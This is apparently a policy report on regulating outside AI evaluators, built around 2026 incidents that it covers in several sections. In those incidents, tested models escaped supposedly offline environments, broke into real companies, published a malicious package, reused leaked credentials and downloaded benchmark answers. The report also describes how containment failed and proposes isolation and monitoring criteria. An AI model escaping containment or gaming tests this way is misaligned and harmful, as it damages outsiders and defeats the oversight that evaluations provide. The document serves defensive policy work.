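None of these mentions security or harm to outsiders. A leaky test environment might lead to revocation if the IVO's plan had promised sealed machines, because the plan would then have been inaccurate. This would give IVOs a perverse incentive to promise nothing about containment. The Under Secretary could fix this by requiring plans to cover containment, and the bill seems to give enough rule-making power to do so.

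Sections 3 and 5, which contain the rules for IVOs, do not mention suspension. An earlier draft, which Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released in June, did, and the Assembly committee's summary of it lists suspending, revoking and otherwise disciplining IVOs among the government's tasks. The July text refers to "corrective action or loss of license", so the Under Secretary could perhaps create a power of suspension by regulation. If not, a regulator that finds a serious but repairable fault might have to choose between demanding repairs and ending the IVO's business. This choice matters more because the bill shields licensed IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so the licence is the main thing an IVO could lose.

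#### Whether an IVO must report its own incidents

Sections 3 and 5 do not require an IVO to report its own incidents. It would have to report on its funding sources and revenue, but its other reporting would mainly concern the developer. An IVO would send an assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at least every six months. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

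An IVO would also have to send a supplemental report within seven days of deciding, based on new information, that an earlier finding of acceptable mitigation no longer held. This could force it to disclose some of its own mistakes. For example, if it discovered a scoring error that had made three developers' models look much less dangerous than they were, it would have to correct its findings on all three and send each developer a report.

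Irregular's fault was too rare to change a model's score much, so a similar one would probably not trigger a supplemental report. The IVO's earlier finding about the developer would still be correct. The bill covers an evaluator's errors when they distort its conclusions, but has no rule for errors that harm others.

Developers would have a stricter duty. They would have to report a "critical safety incident" confidentially to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred. The term covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), catastrophic harm, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in certain ways. The Irregular breaches fell far short of catastrophic harm, which here means death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. They might count as loss of control,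 a phrase the bill's definitions don't explain. An evaluator could presumably use the same reporting channel, because it is open to the public.

#### Inspection and emergency orders

The Under Secretary and the attorney general could demand an IVO's unredacted report and the materials behind it, which the IVO would have to keep for five years. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. These powers would help a regulator check results, but they don't include an express right to examine an IVO's test network. The regulations might add one.

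The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order restricting a developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would also bind others who knew of it and acted in concert with the developer, so it might stop an evaluator's tests of that model. But the evaluator could still test a different company's model in the same faulty environment.

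### Europe's code of practice and voluntary promises

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already have to obtain outside evaluations. Brundage and colleagues report that this requirement includes monitoring after release and applies at least to the extent that a signatory can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs and complies is presumed to conform with the EU AI Act. As of January 2026, many developers had signed, but Meta and the Chinese developers had not.

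The code's obligations fall on the developers that sign it and reach evaluators only through their contracts with those developers. The code increases demand for evaluators but makes no one responsible for supervising them. If several developers depended on one evaluator and it had to stop work, each might be able to invoke the code's allowance for a shortage of assessors by arguing that no qualified replacement was available.

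American developers have also made voluntary commitments, including the White House accord and pledges to embed outside evaluators in their companies. These commitments may well give evaluators better access, but they don't give a public authority legal power over an evaluator. CREST, a body that accredits security-testing firms, has a 2026 module on using AI in penetration testing, in which hired experts attack a client's systems to find weak points. That work uses AI to test other systems, whereas a company like Irregular tests the AI itself.

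### What the contracts settle

Because so little law is in force, an evaluator's everyday duties come mostly from its contract with the developer. Brundage and colleagues found that the two sides almost always negotiate these contracts privately and from scratch, and that regulators and the public rarely see the terms. Developers take part voluntarily and can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

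Practical problems use up part of an already short testing period. Evaluators have run into low request limits, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and model changes during testing that invalidate earlier results.

Developers influence the scope of an evaluation by deciding what access and information to provide. When the paper appeared, most evaluators could only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Few had seen the model's internal workings, its training data or records of how the developer makes safety decisions. Evaluators therefore concentrate on models and report little about the organisations that build them.

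Some developers' safety reports mention outside testing without naming the tester. Google DeepMind often does this, according to Brundage and colleagues, and outsiders then can't tell whether the evaluator was free to discuss its work. An evaluator also needs the developer's goodwill to test the next model, so it has a reason to soften its criticism even without an explicit threat.

The evidence for these findings is not systematic, because the contracts are secret and nobody outside the industry can count how often particular clauses appear. The paper relies partly on its authors' experience, and several of them work for evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, that would benefit from better terms. However, OpenAI has confirmed the finding about publication, saying that it reviews and approves what evaluators publish.

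Anthropic proposed different terms in a policy framework released in June 2026, which the Assembly committee quotes. The framework would require developers to engage independent evaluators regularly and let them publish their concerns, including concerns about how the developer behaved during the review. Evaluators would still have to protect confidential information. Anthropic also suggested setting standards for evaluators and exploring a licensing system. The quoted passages cover what evaluators may see and publish, but not accidents in the evaluators' own test environments. Anthropic found three such accidents about a month after it published the framework.

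Outsiders generally can't tell whether a contract obliges an evaluator to report such an accident, let the customer inspect its machines or warn its other customers. Confidentiality clauses could discourage a warning if the evaluator learned of the fault from one client's records, though an evaluator can usually describe a fault in its own network without revealing anything about a client's model. Such clauses didn't stop Irregular, which says it told the relevant developers in late July, within days of hearing from Anthropic. But no public rule obliged it to warn anybody, and a company worried about losing customers might have waited.

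### Duties and gaps

The table lists only duties on the evaluator and official powers over it. A dash means the instrument provides for neither. The Illinois column is based on summaries of SB 315 by the committee and law firms. The FRONTIER Act column covers the bill's rules for IVOs.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
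| **Admission** | Optional state designation; rules due by 1 January 2028 | Compulsory registration for covered audits from 1 January 2029 | No state approval; auditor must have demonstrated competence | Federal licence for IVOs | No official approval; developer looks for a qualified assessor |
| **Inspection** | Documents to verify the application | Investigation after a complaint | — | Access to reports and supporting materials | — |
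| **Incident reporting** | — | — | — | — | — |
| **Warning other clients** | — | — | — | — | — |
| **Look-back** | — | — | — | Report within seven days if an earlier finding no longer holds; government can order a reassessment | — |
| **Suspension** | Suspension or termination, weighing six matters | Removal from the register, after notice and a chance to cure | — | Revocation; no express suspension | — |
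| **Reinstatement** | — | — | — | — | — |

No instrument covers incident reporting, warning other clients or reinstatement. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends notifying the government and coordinating with affected parties, but it isn't binding on evaluators. Reinstatement is probably the easiest to add, because California's agency has to write suspension procedures anyway and could include conditions for a return. Incident reporting is harder to add because SB 813 specifies what goes into an IVO's annual report, and an annual report would be too slow in any case.

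None of these instruments bound Irregular when the incidents happened. Only the EU code was in effect, and its obligations applied to developers. Even if the American laws had all been in force, they would have helped less than their titles suggest. Suppose they had been in force, Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act, and Irregular held a California designation but was testing directly for developers, as it was in 2026.

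Anthropic found the three breaches by 24 July. If they counted as loss of control, it would have had until about 27 July to report them confidentially in Washington. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular would have had no deadline for telling a regulator, the other developers or the companies whose systems the models had entered. California's agency might have learned of the breaches from the news on 30 July. It could then have begun suspension proceedings over the cybersecurity lapse, but Irregular could have kept testing during and after the proceedings.

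## Deciding which evaluators to regulate and how strictly

A regulator would first have to decide which AI evaluators to supervise. Some run hacking agents with the safeguards off, while others mostly ask models questions and grade the answers. Supervising them all as strictly as Irregular would be expensive and would probably drive some out of the field. Financial regulators face a similar choice, because banks buy services from many technology companies and only a few of those could disrupt many banks at once.

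### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, software that many businesses use to detect attacks on their computers, and crashed Windows machines around the world. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) gives Microsoft's count of 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all Windows machines. The outage still halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. TechRadar's *UK finance regulator wants businesses to better prepare for IT meltdowns* cites unattributed estimates of losses of $1.94 billion in healthcare and $1.15 billion in banking.

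CrowdStrike's share of all computers was a poor guide to the damage it could do, because so many of its customers ran services that other people relied on. Those customers had also installed its Falcon security software to make themselves safer, much as developers hire evaluators.

A shared supplier's failure isn't always a disaster, though. In the CrowdStrike outage, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) saw varying disruption at the firms it regulates and minimal harm to consumers, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes insights on operational resilience after CrowdStrike outage* (2024). However, third-party problems were the leading cause of the operational incidents that firms reported to the FCA between 2022 and 2023, according to its review, *CrowdStrike outage*.

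### How the EU and the UK choose critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets the three European financial supervisory authorities oversee a technology supplier directly if it is critical to the financial sector. They begin with the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. They then apply a two-step test from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024). The first step is mostly numerical, and a supplier has to meet every part of it:

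- In at least one category of financial firm, the supplier supports critical or important functions at 10% or more of the firms, and those firms hold 10% or more of the category's assets.
- Its customers include at least one bank of global systemic importance, three other systemically important banks, or one such bank with a particularly high importance score. It must also serve systemically important firms that aren't banks.
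- At least 10% of the firms in some category have no alternative supplier with enough capacity, or would find it highly difficult to move to one.

In the second step, the authorities judge how badly customers would suffer if the service stopped, how far the important customers depend on one another, and whether the supplier relies on the same subcontractors as others. Under DORA, a supplier has six weeks to respond to the assessment (Springlex, *Article 31 Designation of critical ICT third-party service providers*, 2022). Suppliers that the authorities haven't chosen can apply to be designated as critical.

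The authorities announced their first designations on 18 November 2025, in ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They designated 19 providers, including cloud, data-centre and network companies and suppliers of specialised financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that in December 2026 the list still had no specialist AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, though the official who directs DORA oversight expected some to qualify in future. They would qualify as suppliers to banks, so designating them wouldn't make anyone responsible for how an evaluator tests their models.

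The UK test for designating critical suppliers to the financial sector has no numerical thresholds. Under *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (HM Treasury, 2024), the Treasury can designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how important the service is to essential activities, and the number and type of firms that use it. The financial regulators usually recommend a candidate. The Treasury then expects the process to take about six months, including about three for the supplier to make its case. It can later remove a designation.

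The first four British designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). CrowdStrike isn't among the nine. The regulators oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system, and financial firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

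Both regimes choose suppliers one by one, which is slow. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee began monitoring the risk in 2017 and warned in 2021 about growing reliance on a few providers. Parliament passed the law in 2023, and the first designations came three years later. Irregular was testing models for several leading developers about three years after it was founded. An AI regulator would do better to write criteria that automatically bring an evaluator under supervision once it takes on certain work.

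### The common-mode calculation

Regulators single out shared suppliers because sharing a supplier changes how likely its customers are to all have trouble at once. The numbers here are illustrative because nobody has published figures on how often evaluators have faults or how many of those faults are shared.

Suppose three developers each face a 5% chance per year that a fault at an evaluator affects them. If the faults are independent, the chance that all three are affected in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%, or about once in 8,000 years.

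Now suppose that a fifth of each developer's 5% comes from a fault they all share. There is then a 1% chance per year of a shared fault, which hits all three, and the other faults remain independent. The formula is:

P(all three) = s + (1 − s) × r³

Here *s* is the chance of a shared fault, 1%, and *r* is each developer's chance of a separate fault in a year without a shared one. To keep each developer's total at 5%, *r* has to be (0.05 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01), or about 4.04%. The answer is about 1%, roughly 80 times the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from *s*. If only a twentieth of the fault probability were shared, the chance would still be about 0.26%, or 21 times the independent figure.

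The expected number of developers hit by a fault is the same in both cases, 3 × 5% = 0.15 per year. Sharing lowers the chance that at least one is hit from 14.3% to 12.5%, but in a year with a fault, all three are much more likely to be hit.

The calculation assumes that a shared fault always reaches all three developers, that the other faults are independent, and that sharing an evaluator leaves each developer's 5% chance unchanged. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because one large evaluator with a good security team might have fewer faults than three small ones. If using it cut each developer's chance to 1%, all of it from shared faults, the chance that all three are affected would still be 1%, but the expected number affected would fall from 0.15 to 0.03. Breaking up a good evaluator to avoid common-mode failures could do more harm than good.

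The kind of harm a fault causes also matters. The number of developers an evaluator serves is a good indicator of the harm its scoring errors could cause, but a much weaker indicator of the harm from break-ins by models it tests. If a scoring error makes three developers' models look safe on the same day, nobody has a sound result to compare the others with, which is worse than three separate errors in different years. But when a model breaks into a company, the harm to that company is the same whether or not the same evaluator's tests also led to break-ins elsewhere.

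### Criteria for AI evaluators

DORA and the UK regime address how a service failure affects customers. Irregular's customers kept getting their tests, but companies that had never dealt with Irregular suffered the direct damage. An AI regulator therefore needs to consider how dangerous a test is as well as how many developers rely on the evaluator. DORA requires a supplier to meet all its main criteria, but for AI evaluators either danger or widespread reliance should be enough, because an evaluator with a single client can still fail to contain a model that then attacks a hospital.

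Five criteria would cover most of the decision. One is the *number of developers served*. DORA's 10% thresholds wouldn't work here, because if there were eight frontier developers, an evaluator with a single client would serve 12.5% of the market. A threshold of perhaps three developers would work better. The regulator would also need to know who tests for whom, which isn't always clear from published safety reports. Developers could file a confidential list of their evaluators, much as banks list their technology contracts.

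A flaw in shared software can affect evaluators that have no clients in common. The US firm Frontier Security tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with benchmark software from the UK AI Security Institute. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* explains that a list of permitted sites, intended for maintaining software packages, left the code-hosting site GitHub reachable. Kimi downloaded the benchmark's files from there and read the answers. Any other evaluator that used the same benchmark and left GitHub open could have got an equally worthless score. Developers who hire different evaluators for safety's sake may therefore gain little if those evaluators all run the same software.

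Regulators should judge the *danger of the test* by what the model could do if the containment failed. Irregular's faulty tests were supposed to be offline, so a rule that set looser requirements for offline tests would have loosened them for the tests that caused the trouble.

*Access to unreleased models* matters because anyone who stole an evaluator's login could use models the public can't. But this criterion isn't enough on its own. Anyone can download and run Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and Frontier's chief executive said the model lacked guardrails that would have stopped it from taking the answers.

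*Ease of replacement* is how quickly a developer could get a comparable test elsewhere, including the time to sign a contract and build a test environment. If replacing an evaluator would take months, the regulator should inspect it more closely up front, because suspending it later could leave several developers without a test.

### Three tiers of supervision

Regulators could use these criteria to sort evaluators into three tiers by the worst failure that is reasonably likely. Each tier would add duties to those of the tier below it.

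| Tier | Worst plausible failure | Example | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A wrong result for one or two developers | A university group that measures the honesty of an unreleased model | Keeps a confidential record of clients, tests and software, so that it can send warnings |
| Standard supervision | A wrong result for three or more developers, or a leak of dangerous material or model access | SecureBio's biology tests | Also requires accreditation and reports of serious defects |
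| Full supervision | A model harms outsiders, or several developers lose a test they can't replace in time | Irregular's hacking tests | Also inspects the test environments and can stop the tests |

The tiers should apply to kinds of test. Similarly, in the UK regime, the Treasury designates a whole company but the regulators oversee only certain services. If Irregular also ran a simple question-and-answer test for one developer, that test wouldn't need the same inspections as its hacking simulations.

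Some evaluators would be hard to assign to a tier. METR's time-horizon test of GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't a hacking test, which suggests standard supervision, but some of the model's cheating resembled hacking. A regulator could reasonably put such tests in the top tier if the model had tools that might reach outside systems.

The cost of full supervision is a more serious problem. Amazon can afford a compliance department, but Irregular has about 45 employees and a new competitor would have fewer. If the rules kept competitors out, developers would depend even more on the remaining evaluators, and common-mode failures would become more likely. The lower tiers help newcomers that start with safer tests, but not those that want to run hacking tests. It's hard to see how a regulator could safely exempt that second group, since a small evaluator's mistake can hurt outsiders as much as a large one's.

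Evaluators might also advertise a place in the top tier as a mark of quality. Rachel Blake, the British minister responsible for the financial regime, tried to prevent similar claims by stating in a letter that designation implies no judgement about a supplier's quality, security or reliability (excerpted in Beyond The Vote, *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime*, 2026). An AI regulator should say the same, because an evaluator would be in the top tier for running dangerous or hard-to-replace tests, whether or not it ran them well.

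### Institutes, researchers and subcontractors

Public institutes should meet the same containment standards as companies. After its July incident, the UK AI Security Institute clearly meets the danger criterion, and it probably meets the shared-software criterion too, because Frontier Security has used the institute's software. A government may be reluctant to license or fine its own institute, and some of the institute's work may be secret, but another public body could still inspect it and publish what it can. DORA exempts certain suppliers that the central banks already oversee, and an AI regulator could likewise exempt an institute that another body actually supervised.

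How strictly academic evaluators are regulated should depend more on the tests they run than on who employs them. A student who asks a released chatbot a thousand medical questions should not have to register. A university laboratory that runs hacking agents with the safeguards off belongs in the top regulatory tier, even if it does the work for free and publishes all of its results.

Independent researchers often need protection from developers more than they need supervision. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven major AI companies and found that none fully protected outside research. The companies' terms of service prohibited much of it, and researchers risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. The brief proposes a safe harbour, in which developers promise not to punish researchers who test their systems in good faith. Conventional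 software security already has voluntary promises of this kind and safeguards from the US Department of Justice.

A careless registration rule could leave these researchers worse off, because a developer could use their lack of registration to dismiss an embarrassing finding or threaten them. The law should therefore exempt research that uses a model's ordinary public access from registration, and state that the safe harbour never depends on being registered. The safe harbour should protect researchers from the developer, but it shouldn't excuse breaking into anyone else's computer.

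Open-weight models make the exemption harder to write. A researcher can download one, remove its safeguards and run hacking agents at home, and no regulator could keep track of everyone who does. Registration would mostly cover organisations that test for developers or offer testing as a service. The main protection against harm from anyone else would have to be the ordinary law against computer intrusion.

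Regulation needs to cover subcontractors because evaluators that look independent can share a hidden weakness if, for example, they all rent the same test platform. DORA counts indirect reliance through subcontractors and lets the authorities designate the subcontractors too. The FRONTIER Act would pass an assessor's obligations on to its subcontractors, but the regulator would still have to compare assessors' lists to find the subcontractors they share. There has to be a limit, or every cloud company would be regulated as an AI evaluator. A sensible limit would be to cover subcontractors that control a test's design, network settings or scoring, but not those that only rent out computers.

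### Developers' own test teams

One objection to regulating outside evaluators is that developers would test more of their models themselves to avoid the rules. They already have the staff and the models, and an in-house team doesn't need a contract. The rules would give developers an incentive to move tests in-house, but there is no evidence yet of how many they would move.

The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) argues that regulation should focus on security standards for evaluation companies. However, the article wrongly attributes the Hugging Face breach to failures at Irregular, and standards for outside companies wouldn't have covered OpenAI's own test environment.

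The best answer to the objection is to apply the same containment rules to every dangerous test, whoever runs it. A developer that moved its hacking tests in-house would then still face inspection and have to report defects. DORA does exempt technology suppliers that belong to the same corporate group as their customers, and its recitals justify this by the risk monitoring that already exists at group level. Frontier developers have no comparable supervisor for their test environments, so this reason doesn't apply to them. Unlike DORA, the European Banking Authority's guidelines of September 2026, on services other than technology, keep arrangements within a group fully in scope, according to Legal 500's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026).

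Equal containment rules wouldn't remove a developer's whole incentive to test in-house. Rules on conflicts of interest and the freedom to publish make sense only for outside evaluators, so a developer could still avoid them by not using one. Regulating evaluators alone can't fix this. The law would also have to require an outside test for the most capable models, except when no qualified evaluator is available.

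Moving tests in-house would make rival developers less likely to suffer the same fault at once. In the illustrative calculation, the chance of all three being affected would drop back towards 0.0125% if their teams shared no software. But each developer would then be evaluating its own models, and a developer under pressure to release a model has a reason to be lenient.

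## Accrediting an evaluator before it tests

Evaluators would need accreditation before taking on tests in either of the upper two tiers. Laboratories that test steel, drinking water or blood go through a similar process under a family of international standards. ISO/IEC 17025 sets out the requirements for testing laboratories. ISO/IEC 17011 sets out the requirements for the bodies that accredit them, covering those bodies' competence, consistency and impartiality, according to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17011*.

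The process could also cover developers' own test teams. NVLAP, the US government's laboratory accreditor, accepts manufacturers' in-house laboratories as well as commercial, university and public ones (Leaman and Hackett, 2020, *NIST Handbook 150*).

### From application to renewal

A laboratory can apply to NVLAP only if a programme exists for its kind of test. A legislature or agency can order a new programme, or a company can request one in writing. The company must name the standards or test methods, estimate how many laboratories would apply, and state what money and staff it will contribute. NVLAP then writes technical requirements with expert advice, often from public workshops. For AI hacking tests, the estimate would be low, and it would be difficult to name an accepted test method.

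*Application and scope.* The clauses of ISO/IEC 17011 reproduced by ISO/IEC (2017) require an applicant to describe its legal status, staff, technical resources and all its sites, including virtual ones. Virtual sites matter because an AI evaluator's laboratory may consist mostly of rented computers. The applicant must also define the scope of accreditation it wants, including any limits on what it can do. An evaluator might request accreditation for "offline network-attack simulations", which wouldn't cover tests with live internet access.

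An accreditation body must check its own capacity before it accepts a job (Gravel, 2024, *Accreditation Processes*). NVLAP picks assessors whose experience matches the scope of the accreditation and tells the laboratory who they are, so that the laboratory can object to a conflict of interest.

Before visiting the laboratory, the assessors read its procedures and its latest management review. If the paperwork is poor, NVLAP can postpone the visit until the laboratory fixes it.

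An NVLAP site visit usually takes one to five days. The assessors interview staff, examine equipment and go through records. UKAS, the UK's national accreditor, uses two kinds of check, according to its *Overview of accreditation process* (2022). A vertical assessment follows one job through every stage, and a horizontal assessment examines one requirement across many jobs. At Irregular, a vertical assessment could have followed the malicious-employee scenario from the choice of company name to the final logs. A horizontal assessment could have compared the network settings of twenty scenarios, which would have shown whether one wrong setting had spread or staff had repeatedly made the same mistake.

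In a witnessed test, assessors watch the laboratory's staff work. In many fields, the laboratory must also do proficiency testing, in which it tests samples with known properties.

Watching simulations would have been a poor way to find Irregular's fault. Irregular reports incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, so an assessor who watched 1,000 of them would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing a break-in. The assessor could have found the fault much faster by trying to open an outside website from a test machine.

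*Decision.* NVLAP gives the laboratory 30 days to explain what caused each failing and provide evidence that it has been fixed. Under ISO/IEC 17011, the assessors can't make the accreditation decision. They may point out areas for improvement but can't propose solutions, presumably because they might later have to judge their own advice. A successful laboratory gets a certificate and a published scope that lists its accredited tests.

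*Surveillance and renewal.* According to Gravel, ISO/IEC 17011 allows at most two years between on-site assessments and five years for a whole accreditation cycle. UKAS carries out surveillance every year and a full reassessment in the fourth year. NVLAP visits during the first year and then every two years, and can add unannounced visits.

These intervals are too long for accreditors to oversee AI evaluators through visits alone. The earliest of the break-ins that Anthropic found in July 2026 dated from April, and those three months would fit between two NVLAP visits. An evaluator can also build a new scenario in much less time than that. Accreditation would therefore have to require evaluators to produce safety evidence for every run, so that assessors could sample it later.

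### What the laboratory standard leaves out

ISO/IEC 17025 is mainly about getting valid results. Its facilities requirement, reproduced in IECEx's *Checklist for Testing and Calibration Laboratories* (2018), is that conditions "shall not adversely affect the validity of results". Irregular's open connection hardly affected its average scores, so an evaluator with the same fault could argue that it met this requirement. Leaman and Hackett state that NVLAP's general handbook doesn't address safety requirements for running a laboratory, and leave these to the handbooks for particular fields.

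Some other clauses in the standard would have helped, though. One requires a laboratory to make sure that it and the customer have defined, documented and understood the requirements before work starts. Anthropic blamed its incidents on a misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access, the kind of problem this clause should prevent. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup with its customers.

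Another clause requires the laboratory to verify that equipment meets its specification before putting it into service. The standard counts software as equipment. If an AI programme explicitly applied this clause to test machines and their network settings, an evaluator that told customers its machines were offline would have to check that they were.

The standard also requires the laboratory to cooperate with customers who want to monitor its work, which can include letting them watch the tests it runs for them. This would partly answer the complaint that developers can't see an evaluator's infrastructure.

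ISO/IEC 17025 probably suits evaluators that run experiments better than auditors who compare a developer's practices with a rule. ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, fits those auditors more closely. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026) notes that organisations that assess cybersecurity at US defence contractors must meet ISO/IEC 17020. For hacking tests, it is sensible to keep ISO/IEC 17025 as the base and add a containment handbook.

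### The PIP breast implants

Inspectors can visit for years and still miss a serious problem. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants across Europe, which required approval from a notified body, a private organisation that an EU member state designates to assess products before they are sold. PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland for this in 1997.

From the early 2000s, PIP filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone in its approved design. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. In 2013, a French court convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud.

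TÜV Rheinland had assessed PIP's quality system and design documents. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the EU Court of Justice in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). TÜV Rheinland never inspected the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

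The Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. The court left the conditions for compensation to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim, but in another PIP case in 2020 it accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable. In France, the Paris Court of Appeal upheld a finding of negligence against TÜV Rheinland in 2021. The rules these courts applied specified little about how thorough inspections had to be.

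The EU changed the rules in two stages, starting in 2013, when the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years. It also recommended that they check whether the amount of approved raw material matched the number of finished products, which is roughly the check Schmitt had in mind.

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 then made unannounced visits compulsory at least once every five years, and required notified bodies to test samples of the product or of material from the production line. It also tightened supervision of the notified bodies. Experts appointed by the Commission now join the national authority in assessing each applicant, and the review includes a site visit. The authority monitors the notified body every year and can restrict or withdraw its designation.

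An AI accreditation body could copy the check on raw materials. Cloud providers usually keep their own records of network traffic, so an assessor could pick fifty runs that the evaluator reported as offline and check them against the provider's records. The evaluator would have to explain any internet traffic during those runs, even if its own paperwork was perfect.

Unannounced visits would probably matter less than they did for PIP, because advance notice gave PIP time to hide something. Nobody at Irregular appears to have known about the open connection, so an announced visit would have worked as well as a surprise one if the assessor had tested the network. An assessor who only read Irregular's procedures would probably have missed the connection even on a surprise visit.

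### CBEST's controlled attacks on banks

Accreditation can also cover work that is dangerous in itself. In CBEST, which the Bank of England launched in 2014, outside companies attack the live systems of banks and other important financial firms to find out how well they would withstand a real attacker. One company studies who might attack the bank and how. Another then carries out the attack. Both need accreditation from CREST, the industry body for security testers, and the people who lead and perform the work have to pass CREST's own examinations. (Ten companies now hold CREST's separate AI module, according to Infosecurity Magazine.)

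CBEST combines accreditation with oversight of each test. The bank sets up a small control group and keeps the test secret from the staff who defend its systems. The control group agrees the scope, manages the risks and can stop the attack if it might cause damage. The bank's regulators take part from the planning stage and see the findings.

Several of these features would suit AI evaluators. A hacking test could have a written list of permitted targets, and the developer and the evaluator could each name a person with the authority to stop it. Individual examinations would also be useful, because a company's certificate is weak evidence that the person configuring the network for a given test is competent.

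CBEST has a big advantage over AI tests because the target's owner has agreed to the attack and is watching. When Irregular's tests went wrong, the real targets did not know a test was taking place. CBEST tests also take months and use human attackers, who can call someone if they find themselves on an unfamiliar system. Irregular runs thousands of simulations for one job, more than any control group could follow, so the system would have to stop a run automatically when the model left the permitted area.

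### Draft criteria for dangerous AI tests

The criteria below draw on CBEST, the measures Anthropic said could have prevented its incidents, and the controls OpenAI promised to review. They apply to hacking tests and other tests in which a model could harm outsiders.

| Criterion | What an assessor would inspect | Would it have caught the 2026 fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of network isolation before each run | Records of automatic attempts to reach the internet from each test machine; the assessor repeats some of them | Yes, if the checks covered every route out |
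| Fictional targets that match no real ones | The list of invented names, with dated searches for each | Partly; it would have caught the matching company name but not the open connection |
| Live monitoring | Response to harmless traffic that the assessor sends out of the test environment without warning | Probably, when a model first connected to an outside system |
| Tested stop procedure | A halt in the middle of a witnessed run, including the cancellation of accounts and passwords | No, but it could have limited the damage after an alarm |
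| Secure handling of models | Who can use unreleased models, how they log in, and whether access ends with the job | No |
| Retained logs | Old runs, chosen at random, that the evaluator has to reconstruct | Not in advance, but regular reviews could have found the break-ins sooner |
| Qualified staff | Training and examination records; separate approval of each network setup | Possibly, if the second person tested the connection |

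Checking isolation takes little effort and would have done the most good. A program on each machine would try several routes to the internet, and the run would start only if every attempt failed. This check would detect an open connection but not a weak barrier. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's models escaped through a proxy meant for installing software. The criterion should therefore also require skilled attackers to test the barrier regularly.

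When a test needs the internet, the evaluator should have to list the permitted destinations, block everything else and tell the model the limits. The UK AI Security Institute had named the networks in scope for its July test, but OpenAI says the agents weren't told how they could use the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol used a public service to make a server containing attack code inside the test environment reachable from outside. A short list of permitted destinations would probably have prevented that.

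The search for matching names has to go beyond the target company. Irregular says one model left its target for a site with a somewhat similar name and found credentials there. In Anthropic's malicious-package case, a document in the simulation had instructions for staff to install a package that didn't exist on the public registry, so Claude published one under that name. The evaluator should check package names too, and either register them itself or keep a private copy of the registry inside the test.

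Web addresses are simpler to deal with, because internet standards reserve endings such as ".test" and ".example", which never lead to a real public site. But a model may recognise these endings, suspect a test and behave differently. An evaluator that wants realistic names could buy the addresses it uses and keep paying for them.

An offline test is easier to monitor than Irregular suggests in its account. Any successful connection to the outside is a fault, so an alarm can be set to go off whenever one occurs, without anyone having to judge the model's intentions.

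The alarm has to be fast, because Claude's malicious package did its damage in about an hour, roughly as long as the UK AI Security Institute took to contain its own incident after noticing it. An offline test should therefore disconnect automatically as soon as the alarm goes off, and a person should investigate afterwards. The stop procedure should also cancel any credentials created during the run, because GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another company's model had left in public.

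Staff qualifications are the hardest of these criteria to judge from records. Irregular's chief executive blamed time pressure as well as human error, and a well-qualified engineer can make mistakes at the end of a 72-hour job. Assessors should check who can delay a test and whether anyone ever has.

California could use much of this list when it writes its criteria under SB 813, which already names cybersecurity lapses as a ground for suspension.

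### Is the science ready for accreditation?

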